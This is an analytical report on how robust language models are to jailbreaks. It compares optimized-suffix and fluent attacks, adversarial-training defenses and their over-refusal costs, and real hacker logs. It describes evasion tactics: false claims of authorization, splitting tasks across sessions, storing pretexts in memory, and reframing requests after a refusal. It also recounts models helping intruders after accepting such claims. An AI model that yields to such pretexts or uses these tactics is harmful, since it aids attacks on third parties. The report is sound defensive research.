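The HarmBench paper's appendix gives each attack's success rate on 400 requests. It has figures for all the main attacks on 18 open models, not counting one trained specifically against GCG. The correlations below are this report's own calculations from those figures; Mazeika and colleagues do not report them.

The correlation between GCG's and PAIR's success rates is weak evidence that robustness to one kind predicts robustness to the other, because it depends on three Llama 2 models that resisted both attacks unusually well. The linear correlation is 0.80 across all 18 models but −0.14 without those three. GCG succeeded on 30% to 38% of requests to the Llama 2 models and PAIR on 9% to 15%. On the other 15 models, GCG's rates ran from 46% to 70% and PAIR's from 37% to 59%.

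Rank correlations make it possible to compare more attacks. AutoPrompt, GCG's predecessor, also produces unreadable suffixes.

| | GCG | AutoPrompt | AutoDAN (genetic) | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GCG | – | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| AutoPrompt | | – | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | | | – | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| PAIR | | | | – | 0.82 |

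Two attacks of the same kind rank the models similarly, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. Correlations between an unreadable attack and a fluent one are lower, from 0.40 to 0.73. Some of the agreement within each kind is unsurprising, since TAP extends PAIR and GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt.

AutoDAN is a better test of whether naturalness matters. It searches for prompts with a low token-forcing loss, as GCG does, but its prompts are fluent. Its ranking of the models is much closer to those of PAIR and TAP, which don't use that loss. This suggests that which models a prompt breaks depends more on how the prompt reads than on the search objective. But AutoDAN also starts from human-written jailbreaks, which could account for some of the similarity.

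Which of two models appears safer can depend on the attack. GCG succeeded on 67% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna but only 46% of requests to the smaller version of Orca 2, a Microsoft model. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to Vicuna and 57% of requests to the same Orca model.

Plain requests also predict the results of fluent attacks better than they predict the results of unreadable ones. The 0.94 that Beyer and colleagues found may therefore overstate how well plain requests predict a model's resistance to unreadable attacks.

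Eighteen models are a small sample, and several share a developer or a base model. Many of the GCG rates are also close together, so small measurement errors can change a model's rank. But the main contrast remains without the Llama 2 models. The rank correlation is then −0.03 between GCG and PAIR, and still 0.83 between AutoDAN and PAIR.

### Training against GCG

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and teaches it to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues developed a version called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which uses GCG as the attacker. If *x* is a harmful request with a GCG suffix, *t* the agreeing opening that GCG tries to produce and *r* a fixed refusal, R2D2 minimizes the sum of two losses on each attack:

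$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x).$$

The away loss makes the model less likely to open by agreeing, and the toward loss makes it more likely to refuse. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, helps the model stay useful.

GCG took about 20 minutes on an A100 chip to build one prompt, too long to start from scratch at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step, it picks eight of them, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updates the model to resist them. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The full run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s.

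Training started from the Mistral 7B base model. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model but was not trained to avoid harmful answers. The table gives success rates on all 400 requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
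| PAP (five persuasion techniques) | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

In the paper's main text, GCG's success rate is 5.9% against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against the smaller Llama 2 chat model. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack, but it reduced GCG's success rate by 92%, PAIR's by 18% and TAP's by only 9%. On the 200 requests of the standard type, which excludes copyright questions and requests that come with background material, GCG never succeeded, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. This is close to the invented example, since the model almost completely resists one kind of prompt and remains open to the other.

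Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training. That explains the results for PAIR and TAP, but AutoDAN and the human-written templates are fluent too, and R2D2 reduced their success rates by more than three quarters. The gains may depend more on whether the attack rewrites the harmful request. PAIR, TAP and PAP do, while AutoDAN and the templates keep its original wording and put it inside a longer text.

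Some evidence suggests that R2D2 learned to react to the wording of requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues) found that it refused both harmful and harmless requests when they were phrased as commands, like those in its training data, but often answered the same requests when they were phrased politely. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the style of HarmBench. Some of its robustness therefore came from refusing a style of sentence, and an attacker model can easily change that style.

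### Training on continuous perturbations

Xhonneux and colleagues tried a cheaper form of adversarial training that uses no attack text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method changes these numbers slightly, in the direction that makes a harmful answer ŷ more likely:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta_k)\bigr).$$

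Here *x* is the request, δ<sub>*k*</sub> the change to its embeddings after *k* steps and α the step size. The change to each token's embedding stays within a set limit. The altered embeddings usually match no real tokens, so the attack is neither unreadable nor fluent text. Each attack took ten steps instead of thousands of model runs, and R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation for the whole training.

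The team tested two ways of training on these perturbations. Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, uses toward and away losses similar to those of R2D2, along with ordinary conversations. CAPO instead compares the trained model with the original one. It calculates how much the training has raised the probability of a refusal *y* relative to that of the harmful answer:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

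The loss is (*h* − 1/(2β))<sup>2</sup>, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original model, *p*<sub>θ</sub> the trained one and β a constant. It sets a target size for the preference for refusal and penalizes both undershooting and overshooting it. The penalty for overshooting discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN (genetic) | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
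| Gemma, 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% |

Each rate comes from 40 requests, so a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Even so, the pattern under CAT resembles R2D2's. CAT made GCG and AutoDAN much less successful, but it barely reduced PAIR's success on Mistral and did not reduce it at all on Phi-3-mini. CAPO greatly reduced PAIR's success as well. CAT and CAPO use the same kind of perturbation, so how a model learns to respond to an attack can matter as much as which attacks it trains on.

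Part of CAPO's success on Mistral may come from more frequent refusals. The model answered about 64% of harmless requests after CAPO, compared with 100% after CAT. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini answered more harmless requests after CAPO than after CAT and still resisted every attack. The perturbations used in training also mattered, since CAPO without them made Gemma no more robust.

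In a further test on a few versions of Gemma, the loss under continuous attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG. Resistance to small changes in a prompt's embeddings thus seems to predict resistance to optimized suffixes well. The PAIR results show that it is a poorer predictor of resistance to rewritten requests.

### Training against each kind separately

R2D2 and CAT don't show whether training on fluent prompts would leave the same gap in reverse. *MixAT* (2025) makes a direct comparison by training the same models on continuous perturbations alone, on persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests alone, and on perturbations applied to those paraphrases; the last of these is the MixAT method. The paraphrases use the 40 persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues.

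| Training | Zephyr 7B: GCG | Zephyr 7B: PAIR | Llama 3 8B: GCG | Llama 3 8B: PAIR | Qwen2.5 14B: GCG | Qwen2.5 14B: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85% | 97.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Continuous perturbations | 5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 70% | 5% | 72.5% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 55% | 15% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

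Neither kind of training transferred well to the other kind of attack. Training on perturbations worked well against GCG but did little or nothing against PAIR on Llama 3 and Qwen. Training on fluent paraphrases reduced PAIR's success on all three models but barely affected GCG on those same two. Zephyr gained some protection against the other kind of attack in both cases, perhaps because it started with so little safety training that almost any training to refuse helped.

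Training on paraphrases didn't reliably protect even against other fluent attacks. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 97.5% to 92.5%, and GCG's rose from 70% to 80%.

An attacker can choose whichever method works, so *MixAT* also reports how often at least one of the attacks it tested succeeded. By this measure, training on only one kind of attack helped the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model very little. The rate was 92.5% after training on perturbations and 85% after training on paraphrases, compared with 15% after training on both together.

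Adding some GCG prompts to the mixture reduced GCG's success on Zephyr from 12.5% to 2.5% but made training take about five times as long. MixAT also made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model less willing to answer harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. On a set of 250 such requests, the model answered 99.2% before training, 40.4% after MixAT, and 71.6% after training on paraphrases alone. Some of MixAT's protection against both kinds of prompt may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

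The size of R2D2's gap is less certain than HarmBench alone suggests. *MixAT* measured success rates of 7.5% for PAIR and 15% for TAP against R2D2, compared with 48% and 61% in HarmBench. Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% for PAIR in their text, but their chart shows 60%. The studies used different numbers of requests, and R2D2's refusals depend heavily on whether a prompt includes the markers that normally separate the user's message from the answer. Even in the *MixAT* tests, GCG never succeeded on R2D2, while persuasion succeeded 65% of the time.

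### Defenses that do not imitate an attack

If training on one kind of prompt leaves a gap, one alternative is to target what successful attacks have in common. Every jailbreak has to make the model produce harmful content, whatever the prompt looks like. Zou, Phan and colleagues built a defense called circuit breakers on this idea in their 2024 paper *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They train on harmful text and try to make the model's internal activations on it differ from those of the original model. If **a** is the original activation and **a**′ the new one, the loss is

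$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}'}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}'\rVert}\right).$$

The loss is zero once the two activations point in unrelated or opposite directions, and the model can then no longer continue the harmful text normally. A second loss keeps activations on harmless text close to the original. The training doesn't need GCG suffixes or PAIR prompts, but the developers reported much better resistance to both.

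Beyer and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and ran all six of their attacks on versions with different amounts of training. The success rates of plain requests and of the combined attacks generally rose or fell together, so plain requests can help a developer choose when to stop this kind of training. But the combined score again doesn't show whether the defense worked equally well against unreadable and fluent prompts.

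Some recent defenses designed around one kind of attack have also protected models against others. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model so that a search for a suffix tends to get stuck or to produce rare, recognizable tokens that a simple filter can trace. Averaged over three models, the defense also reduced PAIR's success rate from 17% to 6%, even though PAIR doesn't search for suffixes. The rate fell from 38% to 4% for human-written jailbreaks and from 41% to 8% for DrAttack, which splits up a request.

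The averages hide differences between models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, PAIR's success fell only from 14% to 10%, and DrAttack still worked on 21% of requests. PAIR was also weak before the defense, so the test could show only a small gap. Part of Snare's training makes harmful answers less likely whenever the rare tokens appear, which may also have strengthened refusal in general. But Du and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training with the same requests was less effective against AutoDAN, so general refusal training does not fully explain the result.

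*AttentionSwitch* gives the strongest evidence of broad protection from narrow training. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave a model's weights unchanged and learn to strengthen or weaken the output of selected attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. For head *h* at token *t*, with original output **o**<sub>*ht*</sub>, the new output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{o}}_{ht}=\alpha_{ht}\,\mathbf{o}_{ht},$$

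where the positive number α<sub>*ht*</sub> depends on what the head is looking for at that token. The main experiments trained on 30 or 120 examples. Half were harmless, and the rest were divided equally among plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The team then tested nine kinds of harmful prompt, six of which were not in the training data.

OpenChat, a 7-billion-parameter model with little safety training, originally rejected 35% of GCG prompts and 30% of PAIR prompts. After training on 120 examples, none of them from PAIR, it rejected 99% of GCG prompts and 92% of PAIR prompts, and still answered 97% of ordinary instructions. In a separate test, it was trained on only plain requests, only human-written jailbreaks or only GCG prompts, and in each case it rejected an average of 96% to 98% of prompts across the nine attacks.

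These results are hard to reconcile with the large gaps left by R2D2 and CAT. One possible explanation is that changing a few attention heads leaves the model less room to memorize what the training prompts look like, so it has to rely on signals of harm it already has. Six of the nine test attacks were optimized suffixes, and PAIR was the only one that used a model to write new prompts, so an average over the nine mostly measures robustness to unreadable text. The defense's robustness in practice also depends on how much an attacker gains by searching against the defended model instead of the original.

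Robustness tests need to include harmless requests, as another comparison in the same study shows. Standard fine-tuning of OpenChat on the same 120 examples made it reject 99.6% of attacks, slightly more than AttentionSwitch did, but it then answered only 11% of ordinary instructions. A model that refuses nearly everything resists both kinds of prompt, so robustness to one will appear to predict robustness to the other.

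The way researchers group attacks can also hide differences in robustness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tests a later version of continuous training against four suffix attacks and two attacks that write or reuse whole prompts. Two of the four suffix attacks, BEAST and the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues, aim to produce readable text. An average over the suffix attacks therefore combines robustness to readable and unreadable prompts, and a defense could do well on it while remaining weak against one kind.

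### What people find that automated tests miss

Nearly all of these results come from automated attacks with fixed settings, most of them limited to a single message. Human attackers can hold a conversation, notice why an attempt failed and invent an approach that isn't in any test set.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack several defended models, including one with circuit breakers, over multiple messages. The defenses had appeared to resist both unreadable and fluent prompts, and automated single-message attacks had rarely worked on them, but the testers succeeded on most requests. Because the testers were human and also had several turns, the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from human ingenuity and how much from the longer conversations.

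*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tests the role of adaptation more directly by attacking a dozen published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had very low attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers designed attacks for each defense, using gradients, random search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and broke most of the defenses most of the time. Their results suggest that the earlier tests had measured resistance to particular attacks at particular settings. A defense can therefore appear to protect against both kinds of prompt only because nobody has adapted either kind to it, which is a problem for any estimate of how far robustness carries over.

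Unreadable attacks are still relevant to a developer's tests despite the success of human attackers, because gradient search can find weaknesses that people would never find by writing sentences, and a person can run it as part of a larger attack. But the human results limit what a correlation among automated tests can establish. Beyer and colleagues' six attacks include human-written templates, but these are fixed and use a single message. Their 0.94 correlation measures how well plain requests predict the results of those six attacks, and it may not hold for a skilled person who can keep trying.

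## What real attackers use

Skilled testers can beat defenses that stop automated attacks, but criminals may not work the same way. The most direct evidence of what criminals type comes from prompt logs that investigators have recovered. AI companies also report on accounts they have banned, and researchers have collected jailbreaks from forums and chat records, though these mostly come from hobbyists and ordinary users.

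### Logs recovered from hackers

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an unusually detailed study of hackers' prompts. Applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the machine where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the researchers found logs that some hackers had accidentally exposed online.

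The hackers used AI to write malicious software, to run fraud and spam on a larger scale, and to look for security flaws. Most of the time, they simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

One of the most common tactics was to claim to own the equipment under attack, and the models accepted this claim without proof. Other hackers described their work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players practice hacking on systems set up for the purpose, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a risky task across several sessions and files. Others saved a general claim of authorization in the model's long-term memory so they did not have to repeat it each session.

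Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit, assigned stages of an intrusion to more than a dozen specialized agents and described the work in neutral language. None of the agents received the whole objective. The toolkit's operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

All of these prompts are fluent, but they are much simpler than the fluent attacks in research papers. PAIR revises its appeals to authority after each failure, while many of the hackers made a short claim and moved on to the technical work. Their requests were also less openly harmful than those in most jailbreak tests. Scanning a server for flaws is either a crime or routine work, depending on who owns the server, so the false claim may be the only thing wrong with the prompt.

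The study describes individual cases and gives no success rates. Some of the people in it may not be criminals. One user followed the written rules of a real bug bounty program and recorded more than 40 findings with the model's help. Another, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, showed signs of being a professional tester but also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

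A second set of logs gives a rough idea of how rarely safeguards intervened. In June 2026, OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described more than 1,000 sessions from one attacker, who had copied another person's Claude installation onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner found his files, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Across the sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 issued nine policy blocks and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex issued one, together at most one block per 100 sessions.

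The attacker presented his requests as authorized testing. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to find the flaws and write the exploits. OALABS notes that both models were at least a generation old by then, which may have made them more willing to help.

### What hackers did after a refusal

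The cases in which a model objected are especially informative, because an attacker whose first pretext works has no reason to try anything harder. Two more such cases come from other investigations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China who used Gemini. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) draws on a transcript from Gambit, a security company that investigated an attack on Mexican government agencies. Several of those agencies deny that anyone breached their systems, according to the AI Incident Database.

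| Case | What the model objected to | What the hacker did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker linked to China | Finding flaws in a compromised system | Claimed to be in a hacking contest | Gemini gave useful help |
| Attack on Mexican agencies | Deleting logs and hiding activity | Supplied a detailed written plan | Claude continued, with occasional refusals |
| Attacker in the OALABS logs | Mostly, estimating the value of stolen data | Used milder wording and stressed authorization | The models usually complied |
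| Bulk email operator (Talos) | Misleading messages to strangers | Claimed the recipients were former users | The model withdrew its objection |
| Operator of hijacked devices (Talos) | More work on a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Insisted that the devices were his own | The model kept objecting, but had already built the basic tool |
| Spanish-speaking hacker (Talos) | Finding flaws in an app on the messaging service Telegram | Switched to an uncensored model | The new model found flaws |

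None of the six switched to an optimized prompt. Five stayed with the same model and changed their story, wording or amount of detail, and the sixth changed models.

The email case shows that a pretext may not need to explain much. The model had called the planned messages close to phishing, partly because the names of the address lists suggested that the lists came from unrelated companies. After the operator claimed that the recipients had once used his service, the model suggested its own innocent explanation for the names.

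Models sometimes refused requests or set conditions. In the Talos logs, one refused to test a company's systems without written proof of authorization. Another agreed to read-only checks but refused to change anything on a live service. The model used by the Portuguese-speaking user refused to run someone else's attack code against a live website without written authorization, but in other sessions it helped with password attacks after a brief claim of ownership.

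The Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to persuade the first model, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work without a jailbreak. Switching models is becoming a better option for criminals. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of open-weight models are approaching those of the leading commercial models, and that underground markets sell access to jailbroken models. Buyers never have to write a jailbreak and may not know how the seller jailbroke the model.

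### What AI companies report

AI companies can see much more activity than outside investigators, but mainly on their own services. Google's reports mostly cover government-backed hackers and organized criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described jailbreak attempts against Gemini as basic and based on public prompts. TechTarget reports that Google's researchers saw no original or persistent attempts at prompt attacks. Computer Weekly recounts one case in which a hacking group pasted in public jailbreak prompts and added simple coding requests. Gemini wrote harmless conversion code but refused to write it in another programming language.

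By November 2025, Google was describing pretexts that worked at least some of the time. A hacker linked to China claimed to be taking part in a contest and kept using that story after it first succeeded, including for phishing and attacks on email services. An Iranian state-sponsored group met refusals while developing malware and claimed to be working on a university project or an article about security.

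Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that hackers told Gemini to act as a senior security expert. It also describes PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that contains its own prompt. The program assigns Gemini a harmless role, sends it a description of the victim's screen, and uses the answers to decide where to tap.

These reports suggest that attackers moved from copied jailbreaks to stories that fit the task. This is some evidence that they adapt when a method fails, but in Google's examples they did so by writing different fluent text.

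Google also said in May that attackers had not yet achieved a breakthrough against the core security of frontier models. This is compatible with Talos's finding that safeguards gave little protection, because an attacker who can get help by lying about a job does not need a technical breakthrough.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

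The analysis classifies what the hackers wanted from Claude and does not compare jailbreak methods. It reports that 64.7% of the hackers used techniques for obfuscating files or information, which refers to hiding malicious code from security software, not to disguising prompts.

The account with the highest risk score in that analysis belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's report on the campaign, the operators jailbroke Claude by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and by breaking the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. OpenAI described a similar workaround in October 2025. Its models refused direct requests for malicious tools from Russian-speaking criminals, who then asked for ordinary pieces of code and assembled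 the tools themselves.

State-backed groups have money and technical staff, so inexperience cannot fully explain why hackers rely on pretexts. A group that can run an espionage campaign across several countries could probably also run GCG on an open model, but Anthropic's account suggests that the group didn't need to.

Criminals also exploit refusals. According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*, Google found that one group had pasted material about biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to examine it. The method requires some knowledge of how safety training works, but no optimization.

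### Hobbyists and paid testers

Public collections of jailbreaks are better evidence about hobbyists than about criminals. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets. They identified 131 communities of related prompts and 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

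Although those hobbyists had time and shared their results, they mostly wrote role-plays and false instructions in ordinary language. But forum users probably favor prompts they can understand and adapt. The collected prompts may also underrepresent optimized suffixes because Zou and colleagues introduced GCG more than halfway through the collection period.

Chat records avoid the bias toward prompts that people choose to post. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations and found about 5,700 distinct groups of jailbreak tactics. Nobody had asked these users to break the models. However, the conversations came from services that openly recorded them for research, which a careful criminal would avoid. The team also used a language model to identify and name the tactics, a method better suited to false stories than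 to meaningless strings.

Paid testers have a professional reason to use whatever works. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products before criminals do. One lesson is that breaking an AI system does not require computing gradients, since the team often found that simple prompts worked as well or better.

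Testers and criminals both want to save effort, but a tester who triggers an alarm loses nothing and can stop after showing that a flaw exists, while a criminal may lose an account and often needs the method to keep working. Academic researchers have different incentives from both, because a new optimization method can justify a paper even if an easier attack would achieve the same result.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

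The Microsoft lesson repeats an argument older than GCG. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (December 2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. Their evidence comes from systems such as phishing and spam detectors, not chatbots.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports finding no incident that involved gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. It also examines data from a commercial phishing detector that could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 web pages in a single month. The vast majority of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the others contained tricks that had been familiar for decades.

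Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that a real attacker picks the working method that takes the fewest resources, including human effort as well as computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-place team submitted first and the winners last, so the third-place team may have spent less time despite using more queries.

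Published research rarely measured such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

The title states the conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows. In a 2023 presentation, the team asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered that they could not prove it yet.

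The recovered logs support the argument as applied to language models, since simple pretexts worked and hackers rarely needed more. But some of the original reasons apply less well to chatbots. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detection systems, noting that attackers cannot see those systems' gradients and that the systems are not built for outsiders to query. Anyone can query a public chatbot, and attackers can use open models' gradients to build prompts to try on closed ones. AI agents can also do much of the work of improving the attacks. The main remaining technical obstacle is that GCG strings transfer poorly to the leading closed models.

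Even if no criminal ever computes a gradient, some could still use unreadable prompts, because PRS, Best-of-N and SALSA do not require the attacker to compute one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that someone attacking a malware detector could keep the basic structure of GCG but choose changes at random instead of computing gradients.

None of the criminal cases described above involved an optimized suffix, whether the attacker computed it or got it from someone else. The cases come from a limited set of investigations and company reports, so other criminals may have used one.

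### What these records could miss

Each source observes a different group of people and is likely to miss others.

| Source | People observed | How the evidence came to light | Who or what it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | Hackers and some possible professionals | Logs exposed online by mistake | Careful hackers |
| OALABS | One low-skilled criminal | Files on another person's server | Anyone more skilled or careful |
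| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Government-backed hackers and criminals | Mostly Google's own investigations | Undetected users and most activity on rival models |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | Automated safeguards and investigations | Undetected users and accounts with little detail |
| Shen and colleagues | Hobbyists and anonymous users | Public posts and datasets | Prompts that people keep private |
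| Jiang and colleagues | Chatbot users | Conversations recorded for research | People who avoid being recorded |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Paid testers | The team's own work | Methods that testers had no need to try |

The recovered logs may overrepresent careless attackers. The attacker in the OALABS case asked Claude to help edit a résumé with his full name on it. An attacker patient enough to optimize a suffix might also be careful enough to delete the logs.

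An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 950 hackers use pretexts and 50 use optimized suffixes. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second leave their logs exposed, investigators would find, on average, 95 sets of logs with pretexts and 0.5 with suffixes. They would have about a 60% chance of finding no suffixes, even though one hacker in 20 used them.

Company reports have a different bias, because a provider can detect gibberish with a simple filter but may not notice a plausible lie. If many criminals were sending optimized suffixes, providers would probably have seen them. The absence of these suffixes from company reports is therefore somewhat better evidence that few criminals use them than their absence from recovered logs. But companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to keep quiet about methods that still work.

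Criminals' own claims provide little evidence of what real attackers use. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum posts by people who say they use AI to develop malware and other tools, but many of these claims are unconfirmed.

The logs also come almost entirely from hacking, where a false claim of permission is unusually convincing because security professionals make the same requests every day and AI companies want to serve them. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that this puts the models in a difficult position. A person who wants help making a chemical weapon can't claim an equally common job, and some companies protect that subject with much stricter classifiers. Evidence about hackers may therefore be a poor guide to what such a person would try.

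### When cheap methods stop working

The cost argument also predicts when attackers would change methods. Suppose an attacker repeats a prompt until it works. If each try costs *c*, a fluent pretext succeeds with probability *p<sub>f</sub>*, and an optimized prompt succeeds with probability *p<sub>o</sub>* after preparation that costs *F* and serves *N* requests, optimization is cheaper per success when

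$$\frac{F}{N}+\frac{c}{p_o}<\frac{c}{p_f}.$$

In an invented example, each try costs $1, including the risk of losing the account, and an optimized prompt takes $500 of preparation that serves ten requests. If the optimized prompt works 10% of the time, each success costs $60, with $50 going to preparation and $10 to tries. A pretext that works half the time costs $2 per success, so the attacker has no reason to optimize. If better defenses reduce the pretext's success rate to 1%, its cost per success rises to $100, and optimization becomes cheaper.

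This holds only if the optimized prompt keeps working. If the same defenses also reduce its success rate to 1%, it costs $150 and the pretext is again cheaper. The second case may be closer to what happens with leading closed models, because transferred GCG strings rarely work on them.

Attackers also have alternatives that the formula leaves out. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic now sends some requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through a program that verifies security professionals. This should make unsupported claims of permission less effective, but a criminal could steal a verified account. Axios reported that some of the hackers Talos studied already appeared to be using stolen accounts. Google has described groups that pool many accounts behind one connection, so that losing any one account disrupts them less. Stealing or pooling accounts may be easier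 than optimizing a prompt, and so may switching to an uncensored model if it is good enough for the job.

The clearest sign that strong defenses can change attackers' choice of method comes from testers rather than criminals. Outside experts had to use automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-classifier system. Such tools can write fluent prompts as well as unreadable ones, so even these experts may not have used gibberish.

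## Whether naturalness belongs in the threat model

Requiring attacks to look natural makes sense if the attacker must deceive someone who would notice an unnatural one. Jailbreak researchers inherited this requirement from image research, where people already disputed it.

### Where the rule came from

In the standard version for images, the attacker receives an image *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for the small change δ that most increases the classifier's loss *L*:

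$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y).$$

The norm measures the size of the change, and researchers usually set the limit ε low enough that the change is hard to see. A typical limit allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to obey this rule. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each type.

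| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| A given image or video, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that a person would take for a real input | Playing audio that controls a voice assistant while someone is listening |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
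| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attackers may prefer a less visible change because it is easier to deny or stays useful for longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change work is free to make an obvious one. Papers often gave the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

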